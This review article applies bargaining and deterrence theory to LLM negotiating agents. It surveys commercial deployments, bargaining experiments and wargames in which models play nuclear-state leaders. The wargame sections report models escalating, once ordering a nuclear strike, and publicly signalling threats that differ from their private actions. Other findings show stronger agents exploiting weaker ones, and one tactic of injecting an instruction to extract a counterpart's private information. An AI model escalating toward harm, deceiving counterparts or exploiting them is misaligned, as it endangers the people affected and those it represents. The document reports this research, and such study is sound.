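# Bargaining and escalation between delegated AI agents

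## Bargaining, threats and negotiation by AI agents

Two parties bargain when both would gain from an agreement but they haven't yet settled how much each will gain. Economists have had a mathematical theory of bargaining since 1950, and political scientists later used much of it to explain threats and wars between states. Firms have recently started to hand some of their bargaining to AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that read the other side's messages, make offers and sometimes close the deal. Researchers have also had LLMs play national leaders in simulated crises, where offers come with threats of force.

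Growers in the United States sell about a third of their perishable produce on the spot market, largely by telephone, and the calls routinely use up half of its shelf life. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes NegotiateAI, a marketplace that four students built for iTradeNetwork, whose platform connects growers with food buyers. Its process for arranging a sale takes 22 seconds. A grower posts stock, a buyer posts what it needs, and an algorithm checks whether the two overlap on price, quantity, timing, location and quality. If they do, agents for the two sides exchange proposals. Another program compares the resulting deal with others in progress, and a human supervisor approves, alters or rejects it.

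Suppose a grower and a supermarket each use an AI agent to negotiate the price of a pallet of strawberries. The grower and the supermarket are the principals, the parties the agents negotiate for, and each side is the other's counterpart. Delegation means handing the negotiation to an agent, and the agent's mandate is the set of limits it is given, such as selling for at least $900 and delivering by Thursday. A principal's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept rather than walk away. If the grower's is $900 and the supermarket's is $1,000, the bargaining range runs from $900 to $1,000.

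That range can be empty. MACH Alliance's *When your agent negotiates against someone else's* describes a demonstration in which a buyer's agent dealt with several suppliers' agents at once. One supplier would not go below $95, which was more than the buyer could pay, so no deal between them was possible. In the strawberry example, the range is $100 wide, and the two agents have to divide that $100. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. For now we set it to 0 for both the grower and the supermarket, so a failed deal leaves them where they started.

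### Dividing the gain

John Nash gave the first general answer in 1950, without modelling the haggling. He listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should waste nothing, treat identically placed parties identically, not depend on the units in which a party measures its gains, and stay the same when options that nobody would have chosen are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If x is the supermarket's share of the $100, the product is x(100 − x), which peaks at x = 50, so the pallet sells for $950.

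Suppose the supermarket's agent now threatens to stop stocking the grower's lettuce for a month unless the price comes down, which would cost the supermarket 5 and the grower 20. If the grower expects this to happen when talks break down, the disagreement point moves from 0 and 0 to −5 and −20, and the product to maximise becomes (x + 5)(120 − x), where x is the supermarket's share. The product peaks at x = 57.5, midway between −5 and 120. The supermarket pays $942.50 and the grower keeps 42.5 of the 100, without the threat being carried out.

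More generally, a party with disagreement payoff a, facing one with payoff b, gets (100 + a − b)/2, so only the difference between the two payoffs matters. A threat that would cost each side 20 leaves the price at $950, while one that would cost the supermarket 20 and the grower 5 gets the supermarket a worse price. Nash's 1953 analysis of threats depends heavily on the assumption that a party that makes a threat must carry it out if the talks fail.

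Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 puts the haggling in. One side proposes a division. The other accepts, or refuses and makes its own proposal a round later, and so on without limit. What pushes them to agree is the cost of delay, which the model expresses as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round later is worth now. Write d1 for the discount factor of the side that moves first and d2 for that of the other. A proposer need offer only as much as the other side could get by refusing and waiting. If x is the first mover's share when it proposes, and y the other side's share when its turn comes, then 1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the pair gives

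x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

With both factors at 0.9, this is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. A grower whose agent makes the first offer asks for about $952.60 and gets it immediately, because the supermarket cannot do better by waiting.

However, the grower bears the loss as the strawberries spoil before the sale. If the grower's discount factor is 0.8 and the supermarket's is 0.95, the grower's share drops to about 21, even though the grower moves first. Agents that answer within seconds lose almost nothing per round, so both factors are close to 1 and the advantage of moving first almost disappears (at 0.99 each, the split is 50.25 to 49.75). But a difference in patience between the principals still affects the split, however short the rounds are.

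When the parties are equally patient and the rounds are short, Rubinstein's answer therefore approaches Nash's. The two differ when one party has an alternative offer. If a second shop offers the grower $930, the grower's disagreement payoff in Nash's formula rises to 30 and its share to 65. In Rubinstein's model, with an option to leave added, the offer changes nothing, because the grower already expects about 50 and the supermarket knows it would be foolish to leave for 30. Bargaining theory thus makes more than one prediction about the same pair of agents, and researchers have tried Rubinstein's formula, rather than Nash's, on language models.

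### Threats and whether to believe them

The economist Thomas Schelling often considered the same question of whether a party would really do what it says. His books *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) supplied most of the vocabulary for threats between states. He distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to prevent an action, from compellence, which uses one to bring an action about. The supermarket that wants a lower price is trying to compel the grower. If it had warned the grower not to sell to a rival, it would have been trying to deter. Schelling thought compellence was harder. A deterrent threat can wait for the other side to make the first move, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and its target has to give in where others can see it.

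Either kind depends on credibility, which is how far the other side believes the speaker will follow through. Once the grower has refused to lower its price, the supermarket would lose 5 by dropping the lettuce and gain nothing. A grower that thinks this far ahead ignores the threat, so the disagreement point returns to 0 and 0 and the price returns to $950.

Schelling's solution was commitment, a step that binds a party to a later action so that others can count on it. A party can announce its threat in public, where backing down would embarrass it, sign a contract that penalises retreat, or send a negotiator who has no authority to change the terms (delegation can itself be a commitment). Reputation can also make a threat credible. A supermarket that deals with two thousand growers may find the 5 well spent if the other growers hear about it. In each case the party gets stronger by giving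 up freedom, because the grower then has more reason to believe the threat.

None of this is quite enough for nuclear powers, because no state can credibly promise to start a war that would destroy it. Schelling describes brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk that neither side fully controls. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and the issue in dispute is worth 10 to one of them. That side would never choose war over the issue, but it will stand firm as long as 10(1 − q) is more than 100q, where q is the chance of war. It will therefore accept a chance of up to about 9%. A rival to whom the issue is worth 25 will accept up to 20%. Escalation, which means raising the level of harm threatened or done, increases the danger step by step, so the side with less at stake gives way first. But war can break out before it does, and two sides that misjudge each other's limits can both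 escalate past them.

### Why parties fight when a deal exists

Bargaining theory has difficulty explaining why threats are carried out. Political scientists still use the formulation of this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). War is costly, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the fighting produced, and the puzzle is why they didn't.

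Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins with a probability of 60%, and the war costs each of them 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both, and the width of that range is the sum of the two costs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fearon writes the range as p − cA to p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the costs to each side. He assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling, and that the parties can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon notes that his analysis parallels work on why litigants go to trial when they could settle. The same reasoning would also apply if the grower and the supermarket took a dispute over $100 of withheld payment to an arbitrator.

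Disagreement about strength can eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept. If A thinks its chance of winning is 60% and B thinks its own is 65%, A will not take less than 50 and B will not take less than 55, but there is only 100 to divide. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. Fearon's first explanation for why they don't resolve this by talking is that they have reasons to misstate what they know. For example, A might be either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. A weak A would settle for 30, but it would claim to be strong because a strong A gets at least 50, so B learns nothing from the claim.

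B can offer 50, which both kinds of A accept, and keep 50 for itself, or it can offer 30. A weak A would accept 30, leaving B with 70, but a strong A would fight, and B would end up with 30. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is weak, the low offer has an expected value of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, which is better than 50. So B makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war, even though neither side has made a mistake.

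Fearon's other main explanation is that the parties cannot commit themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose A's chance of victory is 60% today and 90% next year, and the territory's value depends only on who holds it from next year on. Next year A will accept nothing below 80, which leaves B with at most 20, while B can get 30 by fighting now. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 35 permanently to a war, but nothing would force A to honor it once A was stronger. The shift in power has to be large. Here, B would be willing to wait if A's chance of victory rose by no more than 20 points, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of conflict to such large, rapid shifts in power. He also disputes a third explanation, which Fearon had allowed without much enthusiasm, that some prizes cannot be divided. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even then, and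 that the problem is again commitment.

Private information also causes problems in ordinary trade, where nobody makes threats. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own reservation value and cannot be sure that a bargaining range exists. They proved that no procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade if both sides must take part willingly, neither can gain by lying and no outsider puts in money. Some worthwhile trades will therefore fail, however well the parties or their agents negotiate.

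A matching algorithm does not solve this problem. A grower who would take $900 but posts $940 gets a better price if a buyer will pay it, but loses the sale if the buyer's limit is $930. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), players traded coloured chips whose values they kept private. Even agents programmed to maximise their expected gain reached only 74% of the best attainable total in the simplest version, though a limit of nine turns may explain part of the shortfall.

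### What firms and governments use now

Firms have gone furthest in delegating negotiation to AI in purchasing, where a big buyer has more suppliers than its staff can talk to. Walmart has over 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often with no negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring people to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in, so Walmart turned to a chatbot that negotiates by text, within narrow preset limits on what it may concede over payment, termination and the growth of the business. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that the first trial saved 1.5% and that agreements took 11 days on average. After Walmart extended the trial to other countries, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers taking part and saved 3% on average, according to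 Forbes figures cited by ASCM.

Maersk and Vodafone also use such agents at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), but they and Walmart give their agents different amounts of authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone's semi-autonomous system negotiates maintenance and operations contracts and can adjust prices within set limits, but people make the critical decisions.

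Accounts conflict on how much the agents do on their own. Pactum (2026), a vendor of negotiating software, claims that over 50 of the world's largest enterprises rely on its agents, which have the authority to close supplier deals. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic's Project Deal* (2026) describes Pactum's agent as assisting a negotiation, not leading it. Revilla and Saenz have studied large companies' use of these tools for more than six years, and their staged account is more believable: the agents have full autonomy over small, repetitive purchases, and a person decides when more is at stake.

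These accounts describe pressure but no explicit threats. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* observes that suppliers who do not yet have a buyer's business often suspect that the automated round exists only to frighten the current supplier into lowering its price. This pressure is a bargaining threat in the mild sense of Nash's formula, because it relies on the buyer having a better alternative and needs no harmful act to back it up.

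Walmart's chatbot bargains with human suppliers, but cases with an agent on each side, like the strawberry sale, are mostly demonstrations and pilots. In November 2023 Luminance (2023), a maker of legal software, announced the first contract negotiation conducted entirely by AI. One program received a draft non-disclosure agreement, objected to its six-year term and changed it to three years. Reports differ on whether the negotiation was real. Legal Dive reported that Luminance negotiated with a customer and needed lawyers only for sign-off, while Digital Watch's *Luminance Autopilot first AI to successfully negotiate a contract without human intervention* describes a simulated exchange between two imaginary entities. In March 2026 Luminance (2026) still had its agent-to-agent product in beta with selected customers, and planned a general launch that spring. NegotiateAI's designers drew on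 182,812 simulated negotiations, over 90% of which ended in agreement, but its pilot with live buyers and sellers had not started as of August 2026.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a research contest on about the same scale as those simulations, with 180,098 negotiations between agents following instructions written by 278 people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* also had agents on both sides of each trade, but they represented individual volunteers, not firms.

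Governments differ from firms in what they stand to lose and in what outsiders can find out. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models are entering defence and national-security work. By their count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those pledges do not cover conventional threats or the drafting of ultimatums, and they do not rule out advice from language models.

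Jensen and colleagues worry about the advisory role, in which a model may shape the assessments and the list of options that reach an official, who then decides. That official has not delegated the bargaining, even if the model's list influenced the decision. The crisis studies that Jensen and colleagues review are wargames and sets of test questions in which a model plays a state or recommends what a state should do. None of them records a government letting a model bargain for it in a real crisis. Unlike a Walmart supplier contract, a simulated ultimatum binds no one and costs no one money, so results from one setting do not carry over to the other without further argument.

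Writers on the subject tend toward one of three views. The first is that classic bargaining theory fits AI negotiators, perhaps better than it fits people, because a program can do the calculations the theory assumes. The second is that models in a crisis depart from deterrence theory, because when one makes a threat, the other tends to escalate, whereas the theory predicts restraint. The third is that delegation itself changes the bargain, because the principal must instruct the agent in advance and can see and control only part of what it does.

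## The view that classic bargaining theory fits AI negotiators

Economists built their bargaining models around parties who know exactly what they want, work out what the other side will accept and never lose their temper. People fit that description badly, but AI agents might fit it better. For example, a grower can give its agent a goal and a reservation value in writing, and the agent can redo the arithmetic before every offer without getting tired or offended. But LLMs learned to negotiate from text that people wrote, so where an agent doesn't calculate, findings on human negotiators might apply instead.

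The view could therefore be right because AI agents bargain as equilibrium theory predicts, or because they bargain as research on human negotiators predicts. These claims need separate checks because their predictions sometimes differ. Each is most likely to hold in ordinary commerce, where the worst outcome is no deal and neither agent has to judge whether the other would do real damage.

### Inferring patience from prices

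*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of Rubinstein's model. It used two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023, so its numbers are dated. One copy acted as the seller of an item and the other as the buyer. The seller always opened, and either could make an offer, accept, refuse or end the conversation.

At first neither agent knew the other's reservation value. Across 100 combinations of cost and value, the agents closed about 92% of the deals that were worth making and about 5% of those that were not. Prices differed from the midpoint of the bargaining range by 8.7% of its width on average. The instructions had to repeat that the reservation value was absolute, because in earlier trials the agents tended to treat it as a target and compromise on it.

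To compare the results with Rubinstein's model, the researchers told each agent the other's reservation value. They held the seller's cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value step by step to $2,900. In the model, the seller's share depends only on the two discount factors, so it should not change as the gap between cost and value widens. In the experiment, the share stayed roughly constant once the buyer's value reached $2,000.

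Deng and colleagues varied patience through instructions instead of assigning a discount factor. They told both agents either to be patient or that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. They then inferred the discount factor from the sellers' shares, using Rubinstein's formula, which gives the first mover 1/(1 + d) of the range when both sides have the same discount factor d. Busy sellers got about 78%, which implies a discount factor of 0.28, and patient sellers got about 63%, which implies 0.59. In the strawberry sale, those shares would mean prices of $978 and $963. The advantage of opening almost vanished when the buyer knew both reservation values and the seller knew only its own.

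The direction of the change matches the theory, which predicts that less patience on both sides helps whoever moves first. But the fit is easy to overinterpret. Any share between 50% and 100% corresponds to some discount factor, so being able to calculate d is little evidence for the theory. The real tests were whether the share stayed constant and whether it changed with the prompt. The values are also strange, since even the patient agent, with a factor of 0.59, would treat $100 one round later as worth $59 now. A seller that opens high and settles somewhat above the middle would produce much the same prices without discounting anything. The researchers present the results as a proof of concept.

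### Bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026) set a harder test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it at $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be about 80 units or about 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who knew would ask for more.

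The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a plan for each side and beliefs about what the other side knows. At every point in the talks, each plan must be the best available reply to the other, given those beliefs. After each offer or refusal, both sides' beliefs must also follow from the plans by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

In theory, a buyer who opens this game reveals its demand through the quantity it proposes, and the deal closes at once. A seller who opens proposes terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and the buyer's counter-offer closes the deal in round two. In equilibrium, deals take 1.25 rounds on average. Liang and Xu gave the agents all the relevant numbers, including both discount factors, but no hint of the equilibrium strategy. The main results below are for each model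 bargaining against a copy of itself.

| | Deals closed | Rounds | Share of best possible total | Same, after discounting for delay | Deals that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

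The agents were good at creating value and agreed almost every time. The small amount of value they missed came mostly from choosing a poor quantity, and about a quarter of it came from failed deals. But they then lost about a third of the total by taking too long. The best models were the slowest, so they did no better than the weakest once delay was counted.

How much a real firm would lose this way depends on how long a round takes. Agents that answer within seconds lose almost nothing, but if a manager has to approve every counter-offer, three rounds could take three days. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figures as a stress test. The agents did respond at least a little to discounting. They took 4.02 rounds with no discount factor in the prompt and 3.39 when both sides had a factor of 0.9.

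Some agents accepted contracts that would lose them money, even though the prompt told them to refuse such contracts. This happened in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations. Nearly all the money-losing contracts came from the two older models that answer without first reasoning step by step. In most cases, the buyer overestimated what it could earn from uncertain demand.

The division of the gain shows most clearly how far the theory fits. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but agents acting for buyers got 40%. When the discount factors were reversed, the equilibrium share was about 91%, and the agents got 71%. The more patient side did better, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the buyer's share changed only about two fifths as much between the two cases as it should have. All nine models produced splits closer to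 even than the theory predicts. A principal in a strong position would therefore get less from such an agent than the theory predicts, and one in a weak position would get more.

The four main factors that Liang and Xu study explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. They calculate that patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation, which fits Rubinstein's theory. A good part of the rest seems to depend on which company made the model. Buyers got 70% of the gain on average when both sides used Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 40% with OpenAI's. Nothing in the theory corresponds to this difference. Assuming that each vendor's models have their own hidden level of patience doesn't help much either, because both sides used the same model and the effect should largely cancel out.

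### Human negotiators as the model

Research on human negotiation might fit AI negotiators better than equilibrium theory does, since people also tend toward even splits. The largest body of evidence comes from the MIT competition in February 2025. Vaccaro and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.5 score each contestant's instructions for warmth (friendliness, empathy) and dominance (assertiveness, pressing one's own interests). The agents then negotiated in a round robin over the price of a chair, and over rental and employment contracts in which both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

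On average, warm agents earned more points than cold ones, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. They did better because they reached more deals, and an agent that fails to reach one gets little or nothing. In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions and expressed thanks more often, and both habits were associated with reaching a deal. But among the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents won better terms when they did agree, but their longer conversations were associated with more breakdowns.

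Contestants wrote their own instructions, so the people who chose a warm style may also have written better prompts in other ways. Still, negotiation teachers would recognize the pattern. Some tactics, such as slipping in an instruction to reveal private information, worked only because the counterpart was a machine, and no theory of human bargaining covers them.

This result supports only half of the view. In Rubinstein's model, politeness doesn't change anyone's payoff, so it shouldn't affect the outcome. If warmth matters between programs, the agents are behaving like people rather than like the rational bargainers the theory assumes. Language may also have less effect where the terms are purely numerical. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the differences between vendors remained.

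The agents also don't simply copy people. Qian and colleagues ran their chip-trading game with 216 people in groups of three, then replayed the same starting positions with groups of LLMs and groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that estimated how much the other players valued their chips and updated the estimate after every acceptance or refusal. With three colours of chip, people reached 59% of the best attainable total and GPT-4o reached 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42–45% across the versions of the game, and the Bayesian agents did best, at 74–80%.

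People and GPT-4o reached nearly the same total with different offers. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and the other players often refused. GPT-4o offered more than it asked for, in some cases five chips for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have left it worse off. The other LLMs usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused.

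GPT-4o's generosity had a drawback that isn't reflected in the total. LLM agents often commit their chips early and then can't make better trades later. For example, suppose a player values blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10, and on the first turn swaps nine of its ten red chips for nine blue ones, gaining $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue chips for ten red, which would have gained the first player $2.00, but it has only one red chip left.

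Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done against a person or a Bayesian agent. An agent that gives away five chips for one is reasonably safe among others like itself, but would presumably do badly against a counterpart that asks for more than it gives. Both LLMs date from 2024, and the players could not talk, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that groups with similar totals made such different offers.

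### What stronger agents do

If the theory describes ideal negotiators, more capable models should come closer to it. The widest test of how capability affects bargaining is *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, which they ranked by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between competing answers. The models had to divide a set of items, bargain over a treaty or agree on a shared budget.

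Stronger agents enlarged the joint total and also took more of it from weaker counterparts. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the capability range of current frontier models. Gaps in ability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games. A principal who buys a stronger agent can therefore expect a better result, but the other side may not gain too.

Liang and Xu found the same thing within one vendor's models. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the gain when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when selling to GPT-5.2. The main difference was that the stronger seller held out a little longer. (Stronger agents also got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal marketplace.) Across vendors, however, a high ranking did not guarantee a large share. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and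 Google. The two findings are compatible because an average trend over 30 models can include a strong model with a bad bargaining habit.

These results fit equilibrium theory poorly. Rubinstein's formula depends on patience and the order of moves, and it has no term for skill because it assumes both sides play perfectly. If the stronger agent wins more under identical conditions, at least one agent is not playing the equilibrium. The gap could still close as all models improve, but the evidence is mixed. Flagship models wasted less value than baseline models but took longer to agree. More reasoning time shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations without changing the split. Zhang, Chen and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning did not reliably produce better bargains.

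Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, in *LLM Rationalis?*, are more pessimistic. They compared four LLMs with people and found that better models did not negotiate better. The larger study deserves more weight on whether capability improves results, because this one covered only four models and measured the timing and rigidity of concessions. But its description of the offers is harder to dismiss. People adjusted their concessions to the situation, while the LLMs opened at the extremes of the bargaining range and aimed for fixed points.

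### Whether the agents follow the theory's reasoning

A defender of the classic view could reply that none of this matters, because economists have never claimed that traders solve equations, only that prices come out as if they did. People don't compute equilibria either, yet bargaining theory is still useful for understanding them. By that standard the AI agents do fairly well: they usually trade when trade is worthwhile, the patient side gets more, and each side's share stays roughly constant as the range widens.

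That defence works as long as conditions stay close to those of the tests. An agent that always splits the difference will match Rubinstein's model almost perfectly when both sides are patient and equally so, but it will be badly wrong when one side is in a hurry. To tell whether an agent is following the model or just splitting the difference, a firm has to examine the steps the agent takes to reach its offers.

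Liang and Xu found that agents followed the equilibrium only in part. Buyers who opened did follow it, proposing about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers who opened proposed about 60, the average of the two possibilities, and so learned less from the reply than a seller following the equilibrium would. High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand ones, as the theory predicts, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when the theory predicts they would do it most. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most successful of the three flagship models when they bargained with each other, yet it was also the furthest from the equilibrium, so an agent can evidently do well for its principal without following the theory.

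Zhang, Zhang and colleagues separate these steps more cleanly in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The agent negotiates with a fixed program whose reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance are hidden from the agent but known to the evaluators. The evaluators can therefore give the agent the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have worked out by that point. If the agent then does better, it had been drawing the wrong conclusions from the offers. If it still falls short even when told the hidden details outright, the weakness is in how it acts on what it knows.

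In an evaluation of 13 agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the frontier models closed almost every possible deal. They differed in how much of the bargaining range they won, how accurately they judged the counterpart and how well they kept to the rules. Vendors tend to advertise agreement rates, but a high rate is very weak evidence of how an agent performs on the other three measures. Classic bargaining theory therefore still broadly fits ordinary trade, but a principal should not rely on it to predict what a particular agent will do in an unusual negotiation.

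### Bargaining without threats of harm

None of these experiments gave an agent the means to hurt its counterpart; the worst it could do was waste time or leave. Liang and Xu set the payoff from failure at zero so that the credibility of threats to walk away would not affect the experiment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did the same, and in the chip game no player could finish with a loss.

In Nash's model, a threat works by changing the disagreement point, as when the supermarket's lettuce boycott would cost the grower 20. Experiments that fix the disagreement point at zero can't show how an agent would react to such a change, whether it would believe the threat, or whether it would carry out a threat of its own after talks failed.

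The closest evidence is indirect and conflicting. Shah and colleagues varied the balance of power in six scenarios and found that the LLMs' offers hardly depended on who had the leverage. If that holds generally, a threat might change the price less than Nash's formula implies. But Liang and Xu's supply-chain agents did make concessions when they were the less patient side, so they can respond to a weak position. Both agents had been told each side's discount factor, which may have made the weakness easier to act on.

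The finding about warmth may not carry over to bargaining with threats either. In Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, suggests that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives will keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly. Threats are meant to make the other side's alternatives worse.

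## The view that AI agents in a crisis do not behave as deterrence theory expects

In simulated crises, agents can hurt each other, which the commercial experiments did not allow. Suppose an agent is considering a step that would gain it g, and its rival threatens to respond with harm h. If the agent thinks the rival will follow through with probability c, deterrence theory predicts that it will hold back whenever c × h is greater than g. For a gain of 10 and a threatened harm of 100, any probability above 10% should be enough to deter it.

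Researchers who think language models do not behave as deterrence theory expects point to simulations in which one agent threatens and the other escalates. Most of their evidence comes from a single tournament published in February 2026, though two studies from 2024 had already raised the concern. Deterrence theory allows for threats to fail when the target doubts them, when the harm is too small or when the gain from ignoring them is too large. It would count against the theory if an agent believed a serious threat, had little to gain by ignoring it and still escalated.

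### Earlier crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put agents in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. In any one run, the same language model played all eight nations. Each day the agents sent messages and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran five models ten times each in three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no conflict.

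All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even in the neutral scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-3.5 chose them for about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose them about 7% of the time. In one run, GPT-3.5 ordered a full nuclear attack on a rival that had acquired nuclear weapons, to remove the threat. This resembles Fearon's case of fighting before a rival grows stronger.

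Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave some nations conflicting goals. In a partial replication, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reduced escalation with short additions to the prompt. The tendency to get harsher over time isn't limited to the oldest models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 tolerated more civilian harm as simulated crises went on. But measures of escalation and civilian harm don't show how an agent responds to a threat.

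These simulations also can't show whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams in *Human vs. Machine*. The teams advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan, in which an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating a whole team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

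The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Of the expert teams that began aggressively, 94% were aggressive again in the second move. The models' discussions were oddly harmonious, and describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. Because the researchers scripted China's responses, neither the experts nor the models had an opponent who could react to a threat.

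### A tournament between two nuclear powers

Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, supplied that opponent in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had 1,944 warheads but only 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post about the study, points out that Claude Sonnet 4 was an older model than the other two.

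The leaders chose from 30 options, which Payne adapted from the escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The agents saw only each option's name and a short description, not its numerical value.

| Type of option | Number | Hidden values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Return all forces to their original positions |
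| Conventional pressure and war | 11 | 3 to 100 | Impose sanctions, launch a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | 125 to 350 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| Nuclear strikes and threats against cities | 5 | 450 to 950 | Strike one military target |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centers |

Both agents work through a turn separately. Each first assesses the situation and the opponent's honesty, then predicts the opponent's next move. It issues a public signal, which states what it intends to do and can include a conditional threat. Finally, it privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Payne's detailed account has neither agent seeing the other's signal or action until the turn is over, so a threat can influence only later turns. (Elsewhere in his appendix he describes the signal as a way to communicate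 within the turn.)

Once both agents have chosen, the program gives territory to the side with the higher action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two hidden values. Fighting also wears down both sides' forces. Any action at or above the lowest nuclear rung has a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs. The side that had the accident knows about it, but the opponent sees only the result.

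In one game with a 20-turn limit, for example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each believed that the other wanted to overthrow its government. On turn 18 GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional offensive. On turn 19 Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it did, and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and expected Gemini to widen its nuclear attacks. It signalled a campaign of several nuclear strikes on military targets, and this time chose the action it had signalled. An accident then raised the action three rungs to all-out nuclear war, and Gemini lost.

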